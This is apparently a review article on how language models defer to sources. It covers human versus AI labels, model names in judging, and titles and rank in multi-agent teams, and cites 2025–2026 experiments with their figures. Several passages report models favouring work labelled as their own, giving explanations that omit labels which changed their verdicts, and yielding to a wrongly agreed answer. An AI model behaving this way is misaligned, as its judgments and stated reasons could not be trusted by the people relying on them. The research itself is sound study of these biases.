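Citations, follower counts and respectful phrasing show whom other people defer to. A model that learns from these second-order cues picks up that deference, much as a newcomer to a group does. In this respect, learning from text resembles human prestige bias.

In Henrich and Gil-White's theory, copying people whom others defer to works because someone earlier in the chain saw who succeeded. The model in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment saw results itself, because the questions and answers showed which tag was reliable. It learned from the tags' track record, which is closer to success bias than to prestige bias.

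Ordinary text often shows that documents agree with each other but not whether their claims turned out to be right. If thousands of pages repeat a myth, a model that rates sources by how well they predict other text will rate the sources that repeat it as reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way. A model can therefore learn from people's writing to defer to a source without any evidence that the source tends to be right, and the writers may not have had that evidence either.

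People can also stop learning from a prestigious teacher once they see poor results. A trained model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so it can correct how much it trusts a source only by using information in the prompt, such as the forecasters' records in Guan's experiment.

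## Whether models trust humans more than other AI systems

Language models generally give less weight to a statement labeled as another model's than to one labeled as a human expert's. It is not clear that they also give it less weight than an ordinary person's. When text has no label, they often prefer what a model wrote.

### Experts, friends and other models

*Who Do LLMs Trust?*, a February 2026 paper by Bajaj and Tiganj, directly compares human and AI sources. The researchers gave four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three sets. They told the models that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other LLMs had all given the same answer. That answer was right half the time for each supposed source.

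| Questions | Wrong answers with no sources (range across models) | After nine wrong LLMs | After nine wrong experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| Moral judgement | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

Nine wrong friends had almost the same effect as nine wrong LLMs, within about two percentage points.

For Llama, the researchers also measured the shift in log-odds on the reading questions. Wrong answers from nine experts shifted them by 8.0, from nine LLMs by 3.7 and from nine friends by 2.3. If the nine had answered independently, Bayes' rule would justify these shifts for experts who are right about 71% of the time, LLMs that are right 60% of the time and friends who are right 56% of the time. The four models tested did much better than 60% on their own, getting 88% to 90% of these questions right. But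 language models tend to make the same mistakes, so nine of them provide less evidence than nine independent sources. A shift of 3.7 is about what two independent models of that accuracy would justify, so it may be close to the right amount.

In a second experiment, one human and one LLM gave opposite answers. The models changed their own answer in only 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the questions and the human. When they did change it, they moved to the human's answer 81% to 95% of the time if the human was an expert, but only 28% to 40% of the time if the human was a friend, so they sided with the LLM more often than with the friend. The evidence for the friend result is weakest on the reading questions, where it comes from about 100 changed answers.

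An expert differs from "an LLM" in both expertise and being human, and Bajaj and Tiganj did not test an expert LLM. The results for friends suggest that expertise matters more than being human. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, found the same in three small open models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Their exam questions included a line in which the user said that a professor, "my friend" or "my dog" thought a certain answer was right. The professor had the largest effect, and the friend and the dog had nearly the same effect as each other.

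Each hint raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by about the same amount on average, whether the model had first given that answer a probability of 10% or 90%. Bayes' rule treats a source of fixed reliability this way, but the size of the shift did not match the source's reliability. On four-option questions, a predictor that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so its answer should have no effect. Two of the models still moved toward its answer, even when the prompt gave its accuracy as zero. Some of the weight that models give to a friend or another LLM may therefore be a response to receiving a suggestion, whoever it comes from.

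### The same text with a human or an AI author

In other experiments, models rate the same text while only its stated author changes. For *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement, once with no stated author and nine times with different stated authors.

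Average agreement was above 90% when no author was named. Attributing the statements to "an LLM" lowered it by 0.85 points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34 for Grok 2. Attributing them to "a person" also lowered it in these models, but generally by less. OpenAI's o3-mini agreed slightly more when the statements had either label than when they had none. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a summary of the study for the public, quotes Spitale as seeing "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content". Any such distrust is slight, since the differences are less than one point.

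Nationality mattered much more. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6 points overall and by 24 points on international relations. DeepSeek rated its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was a person from China, on the grounds that a Chinese person should not be expected to hold that view. Germani and Spitale infer that the models judged statements partly by whether they fitted the author's expected opinions. Such ratings are weak evidence of whether a model would believe an LLM's factual claims.

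In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured trust directly. They used 150 health questions, each with one answer from human professionals and another from GPT-4o, and labelled the answers "Human Authored" or "AI-Generated" regardless of their actual source. Forty people without medical training each rated 12 answers on a five-point scale.

| Who wrote the answer | Average trust when labelled human | Average trust when labelled AI |
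|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

People trusted an answer more when it was labelled as human, but under either label they trusted GPT-4o's answers more than the professionals'. The label had the smaller effect, so correctly labelled AI answers still scored higher (3.78) than correctly labelled human ones (3.67). Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, also gave higher ratings under the human label, though a few of the differences were not statistically significant, and all eight rated GPT-4o's answers above the professionals'.

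Sun and colleagues also tracked people's eye movements and measured attention, or how strongly a model draws on each earlier token, in six open models. People looked more at human labels than at AI labels. They looked more at the answer when it had an AI label, as if they were checking it. The models gave more attention per token to the label than to the answer, and more to human labels than to AI labels.

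This resemblance does not show that attention produces trust, because a meaningless placeholder, "[TAG]", drew more attention than either real label. The models' uncertainty about their ratings is more informative. It was highest under the AI label and about equal under the human label and the placeholder, so the models seem to have reacted to the meaning of "AI" rather than just to the presence of a label.

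*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that model judges favoured work labelled as an expert's, followed by a human's, an LLM's and finally an unknown author's. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source labels swayed people more than they swayed recent models when both tried to spot fallacies, which, like proofs, can be checked from the text alone.

### Preferring AI writing without trusting AI authors

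A model may choose AI-written text because it prefers the style, without trusting AI systems. Experiments that don't label texts as human-written or AI-written can measure that preference. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, had models choose between texts by people and texts by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. For descriptions of products and research papers, the models mostly chose the GPT texts. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of their data, found that the models shared this preference and had no detectable extra preference for their own writing.

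Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, varied the label and the text separately. In 1947, the French writer Raymond Queneau published one short story in 99 different styles. Haverals and Martin took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. People and models then chose the version that better matched the style.

| Who chose | GPT-4's version chosen, no labels | With correct labels | With labels swapped |
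|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

The models had no overall preference between the unlabelled texts. Swapping the labels raised the share choosing GPT-4's version by 34 percentage points among models and 14 among people.

The correct labels named Queneau, so the models might have been deferring to a famous author. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test with "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human", and again with "AI-authored" against "Human-authored". The effect was about as large both times. When 14 models judged texts written by all 14, the effect was 26 points.

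This effect is much stronger than the one Sun and colleagues found, and the difference between the tasks may explain why. Haverals and Martin's models had to choose between two texts that they found about equally good, so even a slight preference for one label could decide many choices. Questions of style also have no correct answer, which leaves more room for the author's identity to matter. Haverals and Martin suggest that in training the models learned people's prejudice against machine creativity, but they did not test this.

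### Users' passages and retrieved documents

In *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues studied models that answer from retrieved documents. They took questions paired with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer and made a second version of each passage with a wrong answer. The model received one version from the user and the other from a database. They mainly tested six models from the generation of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

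False passages from the user misled all six models more often than false passages from the database. Llama 2 7B, for example, answered wrongly 24.1% of the time when the user's passage was the false one and 7.9% when the database's was. The newer Llama 3 8B had a similar gap (21.5% against 6.1%). Across models and passage orders, the gap ranged from 1.5 to 23 percentage points.

The title overstates the result, which is evidence about deference to users rather than about whether models trust humans more than AI systems. The database's contents came from Wikipedia articles, and the prompt did not describe them as AI-written. The user's passage also followed the request "Please read the following paragraphs and answer my questions", which a model could reasonably take as an instruction to rely on that passage.

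Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested this question in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* by labelling retrieved documents as written by a human or an LLM. Mistral, Llama 3 and GPT-4 had to cite the documents that supported their answers, and they cited those labelled as human-written more often, even when an LLM had written them. However, the document a model cites may not be the one that determined its answer.

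### Trust in ratings and trust in bets

In mid-2024, Bo, Mok and Anderson tested eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that models could favour humans in one format and algorithms in another.

Bo and colleagues first measured stated trust. Each model rated from 1 to 100 how much it would trust a human expert and "an algorithm" with 27 tasks, such as flying a plane or recommending music. All eight models rated the experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. The researchers also tried other names for the algorithm. The gap widened when they called it an "LLM agent" and narrowed when they called it an expert algorithm, but the human expert still had the higher rating.

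They then measured revealed trust, which is the trust implied by a choice. Each model saw ten past cases, such as patients who might have heart disease, along with a cardiologist's predictions, an algorithm's predictions and the true outcomes. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The model had to bet $100 on which would get the next case right.

The human had the better record in half the trials, so a model that followed the records would have chosen the algorithm half the time. The models chose it about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance or whether offenders would reoffend. When the human had the better record, the smaller models still bet on the algorithm about 68% of the time, and the larger ones about 26%. In a check where both predictors were algorithms, the models showed no consistent preference, so the bias depended on one predictor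 being human.

Stated and revealed trust can differ for good reasons. When raters see no track record, their ratings apply to a whole category of predictor, and "trust" can cover more than accuracy. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) notes that psychologists distinguish judging a partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from deciding to depend on that partner. A person might trust a doctor more than a computer program and still use the program to predict heart disease. However, none of these reasons justifies betting on the predictor with the worse record.

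Smaller models may have been bad at counting the correct predictions and relied on the label instead. The label "algorithm" may suggest competence at making predictions from data. The wording of the bet may also have favored the algorithm. The example prompt began, "We've built an algorithm and asked a cardiologist", which made the algorithm the user's own product, so choosing it could partly be deference to the user. The check with two algorithms does not rule this out.

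Asking models to explain their choices would probably not settle whether they trust humans more than other AI systems. The judge models in *The Judge Who Never Admits* almost never mentioned the author labels in their explanations, even when the labels had changed their verdicts.

Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments in January 2026 with six newer models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families and got different results.

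| Measure | Models tested in mid-2024 | Models tested in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust ratings | All eight favoured human experts | Five of six showed no clear difference; GPT-5 favoured algorithms |
| Smaller models' chance of betting on the human when the human had the better record | 31% | 93% |
| Preference for algorithms in the bets | Strong | Borderline (p = 0.06) |

*The percentages are estimates from Bo and colleagues' statistical models.*

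The newer models mostly followed the track record, as they should under Henrich and Gil-White's theory when results are visible. In a change from the older models, all six rated the algorithm above the human more often than chance would predict. This change doesn't show in the average ratings, which were close to zero because the models favoured human experts on more subjective tasks.

### When one model reads another's work

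These experiments suggest that the same AI-written message could gain or lose influence depending on how it is labelled. The reader may favour its style when it has no label. An "AI" label may remove some of that advantage, as in the health answers, or put the message well behind a human's work, as in the style test. Labelling the source as an expert might make the message more influential again, although the model that wrote it is no more reliable. A visible track record should reduce the influence of all these labels, at least in newer models.

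None of the label experiments measured whether AI sources deserve less trust. Sun and colleagues, for example, measured trust in the health answers but not the answers' accuracy. How much trust AI systems deserve also changes as they improve, so a model that learned its distrust from older text could undervalue a newer system's correct answer.

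## Whether the name of a particular AI model changes how it is judged

Language models judge the same work differently when it carries a different AI model's name, but the named model's reputation is only one possible reason. Suppose a model rates a program higher when a tag says that Claude wrote it. The reviewer may be reacting to Claude's reputation, having learned that Claude writes good code. If the reviewer is itself Claude, it may be favouring its own work (self-preference). Or the reviewer may rate any program higher when it has a name attached, even a name the reviewer has never seen. An experimenter can separate these explanations by including invented names, which have no reputation, and by using reviewers from several companies.

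### Votes for "Claude" and against "Gemini"

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a short blog post for each of ten titles. The same three models then judged all 30 posts with no author named, with the correct model named as author, and with two sets of false attributions. They voted for the best post under each title and scored every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

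| Judge | Votes for its own posts, no names | Under its own name | Under another name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47% | 60% | 54% as "ChatGPT", 18% as "Gemini" |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 11% | 51% as "Claude" |
| ChatGPT-4o | 50% | 45% | 26% as "Gemini" |

Self-preference does not easily explain Gemini's votes. Gemini favoured its own posts when they had no name or Claude's name, and mostly rejected them when they had its own. Saraf and colleagues write that judges in one false-label condition favoured posts they believed to be their own, but the figures they give, 51% for Gemini and 54% for Claude, are for posts that carried another model's name. Claude's 60% for its own posts under its own name could reflect self-preference or the reputation that led Gemini to favour posts labelled "Claude".

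The names also strengthened an existing preference. ChatGPT and Claude gave Gemini's posts only 7% to 12% of their votes without names, and 1% and 0% with the true names.

Labels changed votes by up to 50 percentage points but quality scores by no more than 12. As in Haverals and Martin's style test, having to choose one text may have magnified a slight preference for a name. The labels also changed on all three posts at once, so a post could lose votes because another post had been given a more favored name.

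Ten titles is a very small sample, and Saraf and colleagues report no significance tests. They also did not include any invented names, so they could not measure how much of the change came from seeing any name at all.

### Invented names in a code review

A code-review experiment from September 2026 did include invented names. It used 63 short Python programs, each in a working version and a version with one bug, so the reviewer made 126 decisions for each author's name. A line marked "submitted_by" named the author, and the reviewer chose whether to merge the code into the project or test it first. According to the prompt, a test would take three minutes and merging a bug would lose two hours. If the chance of a bug is p, merging without a test loses an average of 120p minutes, so a reviewer should do it only when p is below 1 in 40.

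The reviewers were Qwen3.6-27B, Google's Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They answered without first reasoning in writing. The experimenter measured the probability each model gave to merging the code, averaged over the working and buggy versions. The experimenter then repeated the test on Qwen with the instructions translated into Polish and Chinese, keeping the code and the author line the same.

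| Change in Qwen's probability of merging | English | Polish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name, compared with no name | +7.7 points | −2.1 | −3.1 |
| Other models that Qwen recognised, compared with no name | +10.0 | −1.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, compared with no name | +18.9 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, compared with an invented name | +11.2 | +5.2 | +11.1 |

In English, recognised models gained 10.0 points on average from being named, and invented ones gained 7.7. Most of the gain for recognised models therefore came from having a name at all rather than from their reputation.

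The reaction to an invented name reversed when the instructions were in Polish or Chinese. A small preference for American developers' models over Chinese ones also reversed, from 2.7 points in English to 3.9 points in favor of Chinese models when the instructions were in Chinese. But Claude Opus 4.6 was preferred to the invented names in all three languages.

The reviewers were probably responding to the word "Claude" rather than to that version's record, because their training data was too old to cover models from 2025 or 2026. The name's effect was also large compared with that of the code itself. With no name and English instructions, Qwen gave working code a 16% chance of merging and buggy code a 9% chance, a difference of 7 points. Claude's name made a difference of almost 19 points.

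A reviewer that can barely detect bugs has good reason to consider who wrote the code, if it knows how often the author makes mistakes. The experiment did not measure how often the named models write buggy code, so it cannot show whether Qwen's preference was justified.

For gpt-oss, every family of names lowered the probability of merging, and OpenAI's names lowered it least. Gemma's names changed 34 of the 126 decisions from merge to test. Much of this effect may have been a general wariness of outside authors rather than a response to a bad reputation. The invented names ranked in the same bottom group as Google's, and the label with the largest penalty, 20 points, was "an external assistant", which names no model.

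The 34 changes did not necessarily make the reviews worse, either. By the prompt's figures, 34 tests take 102 minutes and merging a single bug wastes two hours, so the extra caution would have saved time overall if even one of those programs was faulty.

The models did not consistently favor their own developers. gpt-oss treated names from OpenAI, its developer, relatively well, but in English Qwen ranked names from Alibaba, its developer, last. Gemma ranked Mistral's models first and those of Google, its developer, somewhere in the middle.

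The three reviewers ranked the names differently. For the 15 names that Qwen and Gemma both recognized, their rankings correlated at 0.15 (95% interval −0.16 to 0.33). For the seven names that gpt-oss shared with each of the others, its ranking correlated at −0.25 with Qwen's and −0.14 with Gemma's. Random error does not explain the disagreement, because each reviewer ranked the names similarly on different halves of the programs, with correlations of 0.96 for Qwen, 0.72 for Gemma and 0.68 for gpt-oss.

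If the models had absorbed a single prestige order from the web, their rankings should have been similar, so this result is evidence against such an order. Seven names are too few to rule out a weak common order (the interval for Gemma and gpt-oss runs from −0.61 to 0.46).

### "Your own" and "another language model"

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that because the blog-post experiment used real names, it cannot show whether a judge is favouring itself or a reputation. They therefore told ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, only that a piece of work was "your own selection" or came from "another language model".

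They also kept writing style out of the comparison by having each model choose 20 of 200 ready-made sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles for a story, without writing the story. The judges scored these selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06).

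This doesn't rule out self-preference for text that a model can recognise. A simple classifier could tell, about half the time, which of the ten models had made a selection, but the judges may not have detected the difference.

The labelled test used pairs of selections that a judge had scored about equally, one made by the judge itself and one by another model. A selection scored 0.43 points higher when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was labelled "another language model". Its actual source changed the score by only 0.02 points.

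| Judge | Change from unlabelled score: "your own selection" | "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

All ten judges preferred work labelled as their own, but the labels changed their scores in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for "your own" work and didn't change the others. GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for other models' work. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, so it was partly reacting to being told about any author. The penalty for "another language model" might also include some general distrust of AI work, which a label such as "a person's selection" could have tested.

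These results seem to conflict with the earlier ones, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash marked down its own name and Qwen3.6-27B ranked its own family last. The models and tasks differed, and both sets of results could be right. A model may favour work it is told is its own and still rate the name "Gemini" or "Qwen" poorly, especially if it doesn't connect that name with itself.

When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with full research proposals, labeling a proposal "your own" raised its overall score, out of ten, by 0.20 points and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

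### Showing and hiding names in a group

*AGENTS-AS-PEERS* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of model names on a much larger scale. In January 2026, 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote 420 questions, answered all of them and scored one another's answers. They gave 55,440 scores with the names hidden, not counting scores for their own answers, and then repeated the scoring with the names visible. The answers appeared in random order both times.

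Showing the names raised some models' average scores and lowered others', which suggests that the judges reacted to the particular names. A reaction to seeing any name at all should have moved all the scores in the same direction, and self-preference in the strict sense is ruled out because the averages exclude self-scores. Some judges may still have favoured another model from their own company, since the group contained two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The averages also don't show whether the judges agreed with one another, because one or two judges with strong preferences could move an average of 11 judges' scores.

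We also can't tell whether the names made the scores less accurate. Margalit and colleagues had the models judge answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and compared the scores with an answer key. The scores models gave each other had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy, compared with 0.54 for the scores they gave themselves. But they ran this test only with the names hidden. Repeating it with visible names would show whether a model's reputation helps other models judge it.

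Hiding a model's name in one place may not be enough if it appears elsewhere. Dietrich (2026), in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, examined this in TRUST, a system that rates political statements. Three models, given one critical, one balanced and one charitable role, score each statement's argument, respect for others and emotional appeal from −2 to 2. If they disagree too much, each sees the others' scores and reasons and may revise its own. Model names appear in this exchange and in a fact-checking model's notes, which the three read at the start.

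Dietrich measured how far each model's revised score moved toward the average of the other two models' scores. In one example, GPT-5.2 scored a statement's argument 0, while the others scored it −1 and 0, an average of −0.5. GPT-5.2 then changed its score to −1, which counts as a move of 1 point toward the others. The table shows how much further the models moved when they could see names.

| Team | Names hidden in the exchange only | Names hidden everywhere | Difference between two runs with all names visible |
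|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude | −0.009 | +0.030 | 0.019 |
| Three copies of Gemini | −0.018 | +0.037 | 0.062 |
| Three copies of GPT | +0.003 | +0.087 | 0.009 |
| One of each | +0.003 | −0.031 | 0.037 |

Hiding names only in the exchange had almost no effect. When Dietrich also hid the fact-checker's name, the single-model teams moved toward each other slightly less and the mixed team slightly more. He concludes that the names in the exchange and the name of the fact-checker have opposite effects that cancel out, so hiding only one of them conceals the bias.

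The data are too noisy to support this. The last column compares two runs of the same set-up, and for the Gemini and mixed teams the runs differ by more than the supposed effect of hiding every name. Dietrich acknowledges that every effect is smaller than two standard errors. The cancellation is also doubtful because names in the exchange had almost no effect, which leaves little for the fact-checker's name to cancel. Dietrich never hid only the fact-checker's name, but estimated its effect by subtraction.

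The GPT result is the most promising because that team's two identical runs gave similar results. But all three of its members were copies of GPT-5.2, so each saw its own name in the exchange, and even a reliable effect might be self-preference. With the names hidden, the teams' scores still moved toward each other by 0.21 to 0.64 points on average, so most of the movement did not depend on names.

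### Named auditors who agree on a wrong answer

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) makes much stronger claims about names. Despite the title, each trial involved one model reading a fixed prompt. The prompt described up to five named auditors, such as Claude and GPT, who would check the model's answer. When there were at least two, it also included a wrong answer that they had supposedly already agreed on.

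The models had to find an identification code by connecting three facts scattered through computer logs. Shehata and Li placed this puzzle in text from three sets of test problems, covering software, general assistance and conversation, but the models did not have to solve those problems.

GPT-5.4 was affected most. With the software text, it found the right code every time with no auditors, 97% of the time with one, and 23% of the time with two who supposedly agreed on the wrong code. The next table shows its accuracy when all the auditors had the same name. Each figure is based on 100 puzzles.

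| Auditors said to agree on the wrong code | Software text | General-assistance text | Conversation text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Three GPTs | 23% | 73% | 14% |
| Three Geminis | 40% | 70% | 17% |
| Three Claudes | 35% | 53% | 4% |
| Five GPTs | 29% | 62% | 10% |
| Five Geminis | 48% | 77% | 10% |
| Five Claudes | 47% | 43% | 5% |

Most of the fall in accuracy cannot be attributed to the names, because Shehata and Li did not test unnamed auditors or auditors with invented names. GPT-5.4 might have accepted the wrong code from any group that was said to agree on it. Comparing the rows for three auditors is more informative, because only the name differs. These comparisons suggest that the name had some effect, but not that GPT-5.4 consistently favored one of the three models. GPT was the most persuasive name with the software text and Claude with the other two, although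 the kind of puzzle was the same each time.

Shehata and Li argue from the software results that a model gives extra weight to auditors from its own family. The pattern reverses with the general-assistance text, where GPT-5.4 got 62% right against five GPTs but only 43% against five Claudes.

Their "Sovereignty Decay Law" also fits the data poorly. It says that the chance S of a model keeping to its own answer is

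S = S₀ · exp(−kL)

where S₀ is the chance with no auditors, k depends on the task and the model, and L is the total social pressure. Each extra auditor adds to L, so S should always fall as the group grows. With the software text, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose between three and five auditors whichever name they had. The big drop came between one auditor and two, which is where the prompt started to mention an agreed answer.

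The order of the names sometimes affected accuracy. With the general-assistance text, GPT-5.4 was right 37% of the time when the prompt listed Claude before GPT and 61% when it listed GPT first, a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. With the conversation text, the figures were 7% and 8%. Across 18 comparisons with three auditors, moving an auditor's name from first to second place changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. Putting Claude first lowered accuracy by an average of 11.5 points, but most of that came from two GPT-5.4 results, in which accuracy fell from 54% to 12% and from 40% to 22%.

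Some of the paper's other claims do not match its tables. In the original May 2026 version, Shehata and Li wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept perfect accuracy in every setting. It did so with two of the background texts, but it was right only about half the time with the conversation text, with or without auditors. They also describe GPT-5.4 as disengaging from the group because it ignored the suggested code in 93% of trials with one auditor and the general-assistance text, but it had already ignored the code in 92% of trials with no auditors.

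They also argue that GPT-5.4 often worked out the right code and then gave the wrong one to please the auditors. Their evidence is a score for how many of the three facts its reasoning cited, but that score is a poor measure of whether GPT-5.4 had found the right code. When it was given the general-assistance text and there were no auditors, GPT-5.4 scored close to the minimum but still gave the right code every time.

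Shehata and Li rank Claude as the auditor with the most authority because accuracy was lowest when Claude was the only auditor. GPT-5.4 got 95 of 100 puzzles right with Claude as auditor and 98 with Gemini, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was clearer for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 89% right with Claude and 100% with GPT. But a lone auditor did not endorse any answer in these prompts, so the results cannot show whose answers the models trusted more.

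## Deference within teams of AI agents

In most of the experiments so far, a single model read a prompt that the experimenters had written, including the words of any professor or auditor. In a team of agents, other models write those words, and they can reply to objections and either change their answers or keep them. Developers mostly arrange such teams in three ways. In a debate, several agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers and then answer again. In a chain, each agent does part of a job and hands its result to the next. In a panel, each agent has a role, such as engineer or critic, and one of them usually makes the final decision.

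Developers often give agents titles such as "expert" or "supervisor", hoping to get better work from them. The titles may also change how the agents treat one another.

### Titles in a discussion

*Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine titles in ChatEval, a program in which agents discuss which of two texts is better. An agent named "General Public" spoke first and then alternated with a titled agent for 12 turns. The titles came from three kinds of power in a 1959 theory by the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven: "legitimate" power, which rests on a formal position (judge, foreman, management), "referent" power, which rests on personal respect (supervisor, leader, mentor), and "expert" power, which rests on knowledge (specialist, expert, attorney).

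The researchers had the agents score both texts at several points. They then measured how often the General Public agent preferred the text that the titled agent had preferred after its first speech. The table shows how much this agreement rose between turn 1, before the titled agent had spoken, and turn 4 for the two sets of texts, FairEval and Topical-Chat.

| Kind of title | GPT-4o, FairEval | GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | DeepSeek R1, FairEval | DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat |
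|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | +1.6 points | +10.0 | +10.4 | +10.6 |
| Referent | +8.4 | +18.3 | +11.7 | +9.4 |
| Expert | +7.9 | +14.4 | +10.4 | +8.3 |

With GPT-4o, respected and expert roles had more influence than formal positions. Choi and colleagues report the same ranking for DeepSeek R1, but its figures hardly differ between the three kinds of role. Its agents already agreed 78% to 93% of the time at turn 1, which left little room for a difference. The task had no correct answer, so the test measures influence but can't show whether it was misplaced.

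Titled agents had influence only when they preferred one of the two texts. GPT-4o in a titled role gave both texts the same score in 12% to 45% of cases, and the General Public agent then moved away from that neutral position. When the titled agent preferred one text, agreement with that agent rose by about 29 to 36 points.

In a further experiment, the researchers recorded conversations between two General Public agents, then gave the second speaker a title without changing what either had said. On FairEval, GPT-4o without a title preferred the same text as the first speaker 91% of the time. With a title, it did so 54% to 74% of the time, depending on the title. This suggests that titled agents have influence because they are more likely to keep to their own view than to go along with what they have just read.

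Choi and colleagues conclude that authority works in these discussions because the authoritative agent does not change its answer. If two agents start with different answers and only one adjusts, they will end up at the other's answer, even if neither especially trusts the other. Titles themselves do not seem to have swayed the first speaker. Its agreement with an untitled partner rose from 91% to 99% by turn 4, a larger rise than with most titled partners. Much of this influence is therefore not deference to the title, which changed the behaviour of the agent that held it more than that of its listener.

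### Rank and persuasion

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave agents jobs of unequal rank, such as school principal and teacher, or head chef and sous chef. One agent then tried to change the other's opinion on a question such as whether nuclear power is safe. GPT-5 judged whether the attempt had succeeded, and human raters agreed with GPT-5 in 83% of the cases they checked.

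| Model | Success when the lower-ranked agent argued | Success when the higher-ranked agent argued |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 18.3% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% |

Higher rank helped in all six models, by about six points in the three smaller ones and two to four points in the three larger ones. In the three models tracked turn by turn, the gap was already there at the fifth turn and did not grow afterward.

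The teacher listens whenever the principal argues, so swapping the ranks changes both the persuader and the listener, and the result combines the effects of both ranks. A model playing a teacher might give way more easily to anybody, much as the General Public agent did. A model playing a principal might also argue more forcefully, since only the first two turns came from a fixed script. Conversations between two teachers would help separate these explanations.

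### A senior clinician in a chain

A chain can keep the advice fixed and change only what later agents know about the adviser. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, built a chain of five agents to write a treatment plan:

1. The first agent added risk scores to the patient's record.
2. The second applied clinical guidelines and recommended the correct plan, A.
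3. The third played a senior clinician. Its prompt told it to prefer common diagnoses and distrust "paper data", and it recommended a wrong plan, B.
4. The fourth checked for allergies, dangerous drug combinations and dosing errors.
5. The fifth wrote the final plan.

With no further information about the clinician, the chain chose the correct plan in all ten runs. In ten more runs, the researchers told the last two agents that the clinician was highly experienced, but also that authorities may be wrong. The chain then chose the wrong plan every time.

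The sentence about experience clearly made the difference, but the agents may have given it only a little weight. If the last two agents were nearly undecided between the plans, a small influence would be enough to change the result from none to ten. The fourth agent's instructions also limited it to procedural checks, so it had little room to question the clinician's reasoning.

In these runs, the chain had no effective check on the clinician once the later agents had heard about the clinician's experience, even though they had the correct plan. The runs can't show whether the chain deferred too much, because the clinician was wrong in all of them, and a senior doctor who departs from the guidelines sometimes has a good reason.

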